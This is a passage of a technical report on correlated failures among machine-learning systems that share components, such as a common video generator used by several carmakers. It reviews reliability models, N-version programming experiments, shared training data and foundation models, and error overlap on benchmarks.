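Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries often do without a model of individual situations. The beta-factor method, their usual shortcut, attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components together, and treats the rest as independent. If each component fails with probability q, then

P(all N fail) ≈ βq + [(1−β)q]^N

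Even a small β can largely determine how often all the backups in a system fail together. If ten backup components each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in 10²⁰ trials. With a β of 1%, all ten will fail together about once in 10,000 trials.

In the blind-spot example β is about 0.25, because B fails in a quarter of the situations in which A fails. This describes two systems well but is misleading for five. The formula predicts that all five fail in about 25 situations per 100,000, when the true figure is about 3. The beta-factor method assumes that a common cause always disables every system, whereas this blind spot makes each system fail only half the time. Engineers have other models for such cases, such as the binomial failure rate model, in which a common shock gives each component a certain chance of failing, as the blind spot does.

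Safety standards contain procedures for estimating β, but software needs different evidence from hardware. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems. It describes a common-cause failure as having both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. For companies A, B and C, the cause would be the gap in the generator, and the coupling mechanism would be the training clips that carry it into all three products. A company can break the coupling without repairing the generator, for instance by adding its own recordings of overturned lorries.

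### When sharing lowers average quality

In the examples so far, sharing a generator changes only how failures are distributed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that, under some conditions, sharing an algorithm also makes decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm never breaks down unexpectedly.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or use a common algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the applicant ranked second. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get an independent ranking of the remaining applicants.

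The value of that fresh opinion depends on two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The second firm must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then less likely to take the best person. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, when both conditions hold, there is an algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that each firm does better by using, whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

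The loss from sharing an evaluator can be small. In one example with three applicants, the firms' combined result is about 4% worse than with separate evaluators. In another, with three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. In an example with fifteen applicants, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

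Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, have since shown that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the applicants hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. If firms earlier in the queue have already hired applicants who account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the bound holds. If they have not, enough good applicants remain that firms could gain by switching to the advice they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least half as well.

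That guarantee holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided no applicant has a negative value and each source is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If sources break the second condition badly enough, the possible loss has no limit. A blind spot is a similar error, because it makes a system wrong about a whole class of cases in the same direction.

The hiring result does not apply directly to cars, because an applicant hired by one firm is no longer available to the other, while A's car does not make an overturned lorry any harder for B's car to recognise. If every company's car is safer with Cosmos than with its other options, sharing Cosmos reduces the total number of crashes. The lesson about incentives still applies, since each company has reason to choose whichever generator is best for its own cars, and none has much reason to pay for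 keeping the industry's blind spots varied.

More of the argument for variety would apply if companies shared their safety findings instead of keeping them secret. Suppose five companies search for dangerous situations, and each can fix whatever any of them finds. If they all search with the same generator, they will often find the same problems, and repeated reports add little. Five different generators might uncover more problems between them, even if each were slightly worse than Cosmos.

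### The size of the covariance

The broader case against relying on a few models also doesn't establish how large the effect is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that few organisations can afford to build a leading model, so many AI agents are likely to run on a small number of similar models and share their failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Overlapping training data and training models on the output of other models could make this worse. Both apply to Cosmos 3. But agents that run on the same model are more closely linked than cars whose makers trained on clips from the same generator, so the argument is weaker for A, B and C.

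The remedies Hammond and colleagues suggest include using a wider range of underlying models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. In the clustering formula, a wider range of models would lower ρ. Gradual updates would leave ρ unchanged but reduce N, the number of systems exposed to a new fault before somebody notices it.

Theory alone puts only loose limits on how often two systems fail together. Two systems that each fail in 0.1% of situations could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 0.1% of situations, so the excess co-failure could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between programs rather than assume it. They add that developers can rarely estimate θ(x) for a new product, because this would take many independently written programs, all run on the same situation. Even a perfect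 estimate would describe only the average pair of programs, and a particular pair could be much better or worse.

A large excess of joint failures would be fairly easy to detect if companies let someone test their systems side by side. In the blind-spot example, two systems would both fail on about five of 20,000 scenes chosen at random from real driving, compared with an expected 0.02 if they failed independently. The test would have to use scenes from real driving rather than from the shared generator.

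It is harder to work out how much of the excess comes from the generator, because companies that share Cosmos may also use the same cameras, buy the same simulation tools or lack the same kinds of footage. A laboratory could isolate the generator's effect by training the same set of models twice, once on clips from a single generator and once on clips from several, and comparing how often the models fail together on recorded scenes.

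## Experiments in which models share a known component

Nobody has run that comparison with generated video, but researchers have run related ones with computer programs and small machine-learning models. They knew what the systems had in common, and in the more informative experiments they changed the shared part and counted the failures again.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. All worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten to remove ambiguities that had caused problems in an earlier project.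 The students could use any reference book but not discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have screened out faults that several programs shared.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. However, at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures, estimates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

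The ratio of about 10 between those two counts covers any two or more of the 27 programs, not a particular pair. Excess co-failure varied widely among pairs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs. That Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so the pair's excess co-failure is above 1,000. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

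Knight and Leveson traced the shared faults to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the specification. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which must be zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs on which the first also failed.

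But the same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. The rest of each program affected which inputs the mistake made it fail on. Likewise, companies A and B could both learn something false from the same generator and still fail in different scenes.

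Everyone in this experiment had the same specification, so there was no comparison group without it. The experiment shows how much programs can fail together when they share little besides the problem itself, as Eckhardt and Lee's model had predicted. It can't show what an additional shared component would do.

### The same test with AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI agents that write and test programs on their own (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 language models in five agent systems and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

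On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is low compared with the 1986 result, partly because one very poor program raises the number expected by chance. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, and pairs that include it account for almost three quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than three expected under independence, a ratio of 155. The ratios for Rust and Python were about 85 and 17.

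Geometry was again the main cause. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. This error appeared in programs from several agent systems and in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues also compared programs from the same agent system with programs from different ones. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 52 came from the same system and 158 from different systems. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of the same-system pairs and 55% of the different-system pairs, so using different systems reduced the overlap only a little. The models learned from overlapping collections of text and code, some belong to the same families, and all of them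 read the same specification. The experiment can't separate these possible causes.

Programs whose failures are heavily correlated can still differ enough for combining them to help. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two thirds of the groups never failed.

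### Changing one shared element at a time

A generator that several companies use is more like a language model that writes several programs than like a common specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by the same model in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. After discarding programs that failed basic checks, they simulated majority votes among three programs and measured how much of the improvement expected from independent failures the votes achieved.

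| Element | Gain achieved when all three programs share it | Gain achieved when it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Sharing the language model did the most damage, and changing the prompt barely helped. By analogy, companies that write their own prompts for one generator might stay more alike than companies that use different generators. The analogy is imperfect because the prompts in this experiment changed only how the model should approach a problem, for instance step by step or with an unconventional solution, and not the problem itself. A company can ask its generator for something its competitors have not thought of, such as an overturned lorry.

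Even votes among different models lost more than half of the possible gain. Variety also did not make up for lower quality. The best combination of two models answered 97% of the problems correctly, while the stronger of the two answered 98% correctly by itself.

The overlap was greater on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues measured overlap as the number of standard deviations by which shared failures exceed the number expected by chance. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of the difference arises because this statistic grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases. Adjusting for the number of tests gives correlations of roughly 0.7 for ordinary tests and a little under 0.8 for edge cases.

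The extra overlap from using the same model also grew after this adjustment, from about 0.12 to about 0.18. A shared source may therefore matter more in unusual situations, the kind developers most want a generator to supply.

### Models trained on the same data

Bommasani and colleagues studied models that learn from data, as the software of A, B and C does. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. To test it, they calculated the excess co-failure ratio for people rather than road scenes.

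The models in each group did different jobs, whereas rival carmakers' perception models do the same job. Bommasani and colleagues trained two models on records of 1,000 German credit contracts, one to predict whether a contract was a good risk and the other to predict whether the amount was above 2,000. They trained three models on a US census survey of 3.6 million people to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance.

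They supplied the training data in two ways. In the "fixed" arrangement, they trained every model on the same sample of people. In the "disjoint" arrangement, they trained each model on its own sample of the same size from the same dataset. They repeated each comparison 25 times and tried four learning methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often than models with disjoint samples. Individual error rates were almost identical for both groups, so a company that checked only its own model's accuracy would not have noticed the difference. In some cases, the disjoint models had as many common failures or more. The difference also shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from the same population are nearly alike.

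For the census models, Bommasani and colleagues found a clear excess of shared failures when they tracked individuals, but it almost disappeared when they compared failure rates by racial group. A regulator who compared carmakers' results in broad categories such as "night" or "rain" could similarly miss a narrow kind of scene in which all their systems fail.

### Different clips from one generator

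If A and B each generate their own clips, their situation resembles the disjoint arrangement because they have different samples from the same source. The fixed arrangement fits only companies that train on identical clips, for instance because they downloaded the same released dataset.

Bommasani and colleagues used a single source in both of their arrangements, and the increase they found came from also sharing the sample. The increase therefore doesn't measure the risk from a shared generator. To measure the effect of the source, they would have had to compare disjoint samples from one source with samples from several sources.

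Their result for large samples is still informative. Taking a separate sample protects a company from random quirks in another company's sample, but not from a gap in the source. Suppose a generator shows an overturned lorry in one of every 100,000 motorway clips. If A and B each generate 1,000 clips, each has a 99% chance of getting no overturned lorries. If they each generate a million, they will get about ten apiece. Overturned lorries will therefore be missing or very rare in both training sets, even though A and B never exchange a clip.

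Tests on still images support the idea that a generator's output has stable peculiarities. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) studied generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, and found that many of a generator's flaws appeared in most or all of its images. Some flaws also recurred in separately trained generators with the same design and training data.

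Recent generators have detectable peculiarities too. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four of them to recreate eight categories of photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A neural network easily told the real pictures from the generated ones, even though many of the latter look photorealistic to people.

A difference that a network can detect won't necessarily make it fail on real roads. In the same research, models trained only on generated images tended to do well on real photographs if they did well on new images from the same generator. For one generator, error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones. This is reassuring about average quality, but it doesn't show how models would handle a category that the generator leaves out.

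Using several generators can improve the trained model. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) proposes combining the output of several generators to reduce the effect of any one generator's errors. In tests with different kinds of generator, this method gave better results on real data than the ordinary use of synthetic data for all but one dataset, where the results were similar. The tests measured the accuracy of single models, not how often two models failed together.

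### Models built on the same foundation

Bommasani and colleagues also expected a shared foundation model to increase common failures. They reasoned that developers who kept more of the original model would get more similar results.

The image experiments used a collection of celebrity photographs and two tasks, detecting whether the person was wearing earrings and whether they were wearing a necklace. Some models learned from the photographs alone. Others started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. Some of these CLIP-based models left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output (linear probing), while the rest fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights.

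The models that did not use CLIP had the most failures in common, which was the opposite of the prediction. The linear-probed models came next, and the fine-tuned models had the fewest. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models without CLIP picked up quirks of the celebrity collection, their only training data, and that CLIP's broader training prevented this in the others.

If that explanation is right, a shared foundation can make systems less alike when they would otherwise share a narrower dataset. If A, B and C would otherwise all rely on the same small public collection of driving video, a broad generator might reduce their common failures, even with gaps of its own. It would not have this advantage if each company had its own varied footage.

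In the text experiments, which adapted a language model called RoBERTa to four classification tasks, linear probing again led to more common failure than fine-tuning, as predicted. A third method, BitFit, changes only 0.08% of the parameters, yet its results were close to those of full fine-tuning, so the proportion of the model that developers leave unchanged is a poor guide to how much they will fail together. These experiments are weaker evidence for this report's question because the four tasks used unrelated texts. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore only compare failure rates across groups of texts, such as those that mention women and those that mention men.

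These results apply most directly to companies that build their control software on a Cosmos model. A robot maker that trains a thin layer on top of an unchanged Cosmos model would have more reason to worry about inherited failures than one that retrains the whole model on its own recordings. The training-data experiments are more relevant to a company that uses Cosmos only to make clips.

### Similar designs, similar errors

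Correlated failures are a problem for insurers, who can pay for scattered accidents more easily than for many at once. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study from the reinsurer Munich Re and the equipment insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, examined three scenarios: models of different designs trained on the same data, models of one design that use overlapping inputs, and models for different tasks built on the same foundation model.

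For the scenario with different designs, the researchers trained several image classifiers on the same 2,000 small photographs of common objects and animals, and tested them on 500 others. Two convolutional networks, a design suited to images, tended to make the same errors as each other, as did two simpler neural networks and two methods based on decision trees. But the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of all the other models, despite the shared training data.

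Very different models can therefore share training data without failing together. How much this protects A, B and C depends on how different their perception models are, and rival companies often adopt the same successful designs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight large language models on the same financial news and found more widespread correlations. They attribute this to the models' similar architecture, although overlap in the text the models first learned from could also contribute.

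Every classifier in the image test used the same data, so the test can't show how much of the correlation the data caused. With 500 images, it is also too small to reveal rare blind spots, since a situation that makes up 0.1% of cases would appear, on average, 0.5 times. Li and colleagues chose not to optimise the models' accuracy, partly to get more variation in the errors, whereas a carmaker removes the common errors before selling a car.

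In one experiment on overlapping inputs, eight models learned to predict California house prices, each without a different piece of information. Their errors were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest among models that lacked only minor information, such as the number of households in the district, and still had the strongest predictors, location and income. A comparable case in driving software would be two companies that buy different secondary sensors but depend on similar cameras for most decisions.

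In the foundation-model scenario, Li and colleagues adapted several released image models to four tasks, including reading handwritten digits and identifying land use in satellite pictures, and compared their average error rates. Models built on the VGG family made fewer errors than models built on the ResNet family on every task, so the averages for different tasks rose and fell together. This pattern in the averages is different from the risk with Cosmos, even though the scenario sounds closest to it.

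This means a good foundation for one task tends to be a good foundation for another. It doesn't mean that two models fail on the same input, which was impossible here because no input belonged to more than one task. If NVIDIA released a better version of Cosmos, a warehouse robot and a car trained with its help might both improve. Their average scores would then be correlated even if they had never encountered the same situation.

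### How far the results reach

Systems that do the same job fail together more often than they would by chance, even when their makers share very little, and a common component usually adds to this. The programming-contest experiment best separates the two effects. Its overall correlation was roughly 0.7, and using the same model raised the correlation by about 0.12, which is fairly small. If the same were true of generated video, A and B would still have most of their joint failures after B changed supplier. If two Cosmos users failed together far more often than chance, that would then be weak evidence that Cosmos was the cause.

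A shared generator could have a weaker or stronger effect on video models than the shared components had in these experiments. The effect could be weaker because A, B and C mix generated clips with their own recordings, filter them, and train for much longer than anybody trained the small classifiers. It could be stronger if the generator lacks a whole category of event, because none of these experiments removed a category from the shared source. The students and the coding agents all had a specification that covered the difficult cases, and the credit and census samples came from complete datasets. To measure the effect of a missing category, researchers would have to delete a kind of event from one generator's training data, then count how many of the models trained on its clips fail when the event occurs in real footage.

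## Error overlap measured in models already released

Public leaderboards and audits hold far more data than these experiments because they record the answers many released models gave to the same questions. Researchers can use this data to measure how often models from different developers make the same mistakes, but not to determine why, because nobody controlled what the models had in common.

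### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 language models. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

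On Helm, when both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, average agreement was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

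This measure covers only questions that both models failed, so unlike the co-failure rate, it doesn't show how often both fail. It can give a clue to the cause of shared failures. Two models that pick the same wrong answer may have learned the same falsehood, although a tempting wrong option would have the same effect.

Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture, which Kim and colleagues could compare only on Hugging Face, raised it by 7.6 points. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. By the Helm estimates, two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 74% of the time. An outsider can't always tell which products have a common origin. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions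 that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 language models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. Difficulty could still explain much of the overlap at every level of capability.

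Faulty answer keys might account for part of the trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and that on some of these they all chose the same answer. If a question's answer key is wrong, good models lose a mark for the same correct answer. As a model improves, such questions make up a growing share of its remaining errors.

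Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to score CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would pick the same quarter. Using the same model goes much further than sharing a generator, however. Not all of the overlap is error, because some applicants deserved rejection.

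Both groups of researchers found that similar models are poor at checking one another. A model that grades answers without a key tends to accept a wrong answer it would also have given. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that each of nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled it. A company that filters Cosmos clips with a Cosmos model could have the same problem, although nobody has measured it for video.

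### Commercial systems that fail the same input

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit of nine commercial services from 2020 to 2022. Three recognised emotions in photographs of faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The providers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. On each of eleven datasets, Toups and colleagues counted the inputs that all three competing services got wrong.

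The share ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%, and on every dataset it was higher than it would be if the three services failed independently. The expected share under independence is the product of the services' error rates, and it is used to calculate the excess co-failure ratio. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Error rate of the best service | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Excess co-failure |
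|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (EXPW) | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

The ratio is highest where the services are most accurate, as reliability theory predicts for rare failures. The best service's error rate is a steadier baseline, since all three services can't fail together more often than the best one fails. In four of these five datasets, both competitors also failed on between half and two thirds of the inputs that the best service got wrong, so a customer would gain nothing on those inputs by switching provider.

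The services improved over the three years, but mostly on inputs that at least one competitor already classified correctly. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, inputs that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. For instance, Amazon's error rate on the takeaway reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. The new version corrected 78 reviews that both competitors misclassified but introduced errors on another 78 such reviews, so the number that all three services got wrong did not fall.

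If A, B and C follow the same pattern, their cars could become safer each year while all three still fail in the same situations. But the pattern isn't evidence of a shared component, because inputs that are hard for everyone would be the last ones developers fix even without one. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups says the researchers know nothing about the services' training data or underlying models.

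### Doctors who fail together

Toups and colleagues also compared two image models with two board-certified dermatologists. Each judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, and their answers were checked against biopsy results. The two models were wrong on the same photographs more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and this effect was even stronger for the two doctors. People who have never trained on a generator's output can therefore have highly correlated errors.

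Difficulty seems to explain part of this. The models' errors overlapped no more than expected by chance on the 356 photographs that both doctors judged correctly. The models' results were more alike on the 155 that both doctors got wrong than in the collection as a whole.

The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicts on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The doctors' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone, so the photographs of dark skin were not simply harder for everyone. A shortage of dark skin in both models' training data would produce this pattern, though Toups and colleagues did not test that explanation. Of these measurements, this is the closest parallel to a generator that leaves out a category.

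### Error consistency in image classifiers

Vision researchers often measure overlap with error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two classifiers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is how often independent classifiers with the same accuracies would agree, so κ is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two classifiers always fail on the same images. For two equally accurate classifiers, κ equals the correlation ρ in the clustering formula.

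Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on altered ones, such as outlines and silhouettes. On the altered pictures, the classifiers agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest κ, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from a different design family.

On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a standard network and people. The images that networks get wrong are therefore not always inherently hard. All sixteen classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which may be why such different designs made such similar errors, but networks of this kind may also learn in similar ways whatever the images. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested newer models on different images, reports a κ between 0.15 and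 0.45 for models and people, so the gap between them may have narrowed.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that error consistency (κ) can't be high if two systems' accuracies differ substantially. This is a weakness when comparing a good system with a poor one. Suppose A fails on 1% of scenes and B fails on 10%, including every scene that A fails on. Their κ is only about 0.17, even though B shares all of A's failures.

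### Object detectors, driving systems and robots

Object detectors tested on simulated driving scenes also make overlapping errors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five detectors on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA, counting both missed objects and wrongly reported ones as errors. Individual detectors had an average error rate of 19.4%, and all five were wrong together 4.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together about 0.03% of the time.

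Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs from a larger group of seven detectors. A rough calculation from their results suggests that both detectors in a pair were wrong about 1.8 to 4.1 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The three highest ratios were for the three pairs in which both detectors came from the YOLO family of designs. Using different designs also reduced the overlap more than using different viewpoints. When they gave a single detector images from five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart, it was wrong in all five views 9.7% of the time.

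Whole driving systems can also have the same weakness without a common generator. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes simulated tests of eight systems, four built from separate modules and four that learned to drive end to end. At junctions with give-way signs, seven systems failed in between 47.5% and 71.5% of test cases, and the eighth failed from both starting positions tried. The systems usually failed by pulling out without enough time to cross ahead of an approaching car.

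The testers chose cases close to the limit of what a car can do safely, so the published failure rates don't apply to normal driving. The rates also don't show whether the systems failed in the same cases. Two systems that each fail in 60% of cases could both fail in anywhere from 20% to 60% of cases. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found that planners with nearly equal scores can fail in quite different ways.

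By contrast, the robotics study *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found low error overlap among 13 AI judges that watch a recording of a robot and decide whether it completed its task. Developers use such judges to filter training data, among other things. On average, both judges in a pair were wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong. Independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap on roughly 23%, so a typical pair shared few errors beyond chance. Combining judges still helped very little. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone.

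Despite the low average, the judges also had a weakness in common. All 13 did little better than guessing on assembly tasks in which success depends on whether two parts made contact. When the researchers set aside two judges that almost always answered "failure", they found that the other eleven had all misjudged the same 59 of the 2,197 attempts. If their errors had been independent, there would probably not have been even one attempt that all eleven misjudged.

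### The baseline problem

Models can fail on the same inputs because those inputs are hard, or because the whole field uses similar data and methods. The effect of a shared generator is only the overlap in errors beyond what these causes produce.

Adjusting for difficulty can remove the overlap that shared training data causes. Toups and colleagues could reproduce the overlap between commercial services by assuming that a fraction of the inputs, typically 20% to 30%, were between two and five times as hard as average. But their calculation also assumes that the same inputs are hard for every service, which could itself result from similar training data. If overturned lorries are missing from every developer's training clips, for example, and every model fails on them, an analyst who measures difficulty by counting failed models will label these scenes "hard" and adjust away the shared failures.

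Human judgement is a more independent measure of difficulty. In one of the emotion datasets, ten people had labelled each face. The commercial services failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that people found clear. Most drivers would recognise an overturned lorry in daylight, so if every company's car missed it, the difficulty of the scene would be a poor explanation.

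The high baseline could mean that a shared generator adds few joint failures. Suppose A and B each fail on 10,000 of a million scenes and already fail together on 6,000, about the same proportion as for the takeaway reviews. If their error rates stay the same, sharing a generator can add at most 4,000 joint failures. The Hugging Face results are consistent with a small addition, since the average pair of models agreed about 30 points more than chance and having the same developer added only about 7.

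The opposite interpretation is that a shared generator removes one of the few differences left between rival carmakers' systems. If the companies already use similar networks, cameras and public datasets, their private footage may be the main reason B's car copes with 4,000 scenes that A's car fails on. Those scenes are useful to both companies because comparing two cars exposes a problem only when one of them gets the scene right. Replacing private footage with clips from one generator would put more of this variety at risk than adding the clips to the footage.

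The two interpretations are compatible because a rare blind spot hardly affects the total. If a gap in the generator makes both companies fail on 100 scenes with overturned lorries that one of them would otherwise have handled, their joint failures rise by less than 2%, from 6,000 to 6,100. The evidence from released models favours a small effect on overall overlap, but it can't rule out a large effect on one kind of scene.

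## Experiments that train driving and robot models on generated video

A gap in a generator becomes a blind spot in several companies' products only if the gap is stable and the downstream models learn it. Several research groups have trained driving and robot models on generated video, then tested them on real recordings, real robots or simulated tasks. Because they measured only how well individual models performed, their results can show whether generators have defects and whether training passes them on, but not whether this makes different models fail together.

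### Driving models trained on Cosmos clips

The most detailed driving results come from NVIDIA's own researchers. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) post-trained the first generation of Cosmos on about 20,000 hours of driving video and used it to re-render recorded clips from their road layouts, much as Company C does. A language model rewrites each clip's description for seven conditions, such as snow, fog and night, with instructions to keep the scene and actions the same. Cosmos then redraws the scene to match each description. Each recorded event therefore gets seven new appearances, but the process adds no new events.

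Ren and colleagues trained a model to detect lane markings on 2,000 real clips, with and without generated clips added, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. For comparison, they also used Albumentations, an image-editing library that alters pixels to imitate rain, fog and darkness. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the model misses lanes or reports them wrongly.

| Real test clips | No added clips | One pixel-edited clip per two real | One Cosmos clip per two real | One Cosmos clip per real clip |
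|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.581 |

The improvement in real rain and fog is evidence against a major defect in how Cosmos generates bad weather. But with one added clip for every two real ones, the simple pixel effects produced half of the overall gain, so only the other half is clearly due to Cosmos.

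Gains from extra training can also be mistaken for gains from generated data. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that earlier studies usually trained models with generated data for twice as many rounds as models with only real data. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training on real data too, the real-data detector scored 38.4, while detectors trained on real data plus clips from four earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1. Their own method, which inserts 3D models of objects into real scenes, reached 38.7 with 420 generated samples added to 28,130 real ones.

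If generated clips change a detector so little, their defects may not change it much either. This is less reassuring for rare events, because a company has few real examples to outweigh the generated ones. Ren and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Adding Cosmos clips raised the lane score in fog by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips, but by only 2.4% with 20,000. A company with plenty of its own footage benefits less from the generator, and the generator's defects probably affect its models less.

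### What a better average can hide

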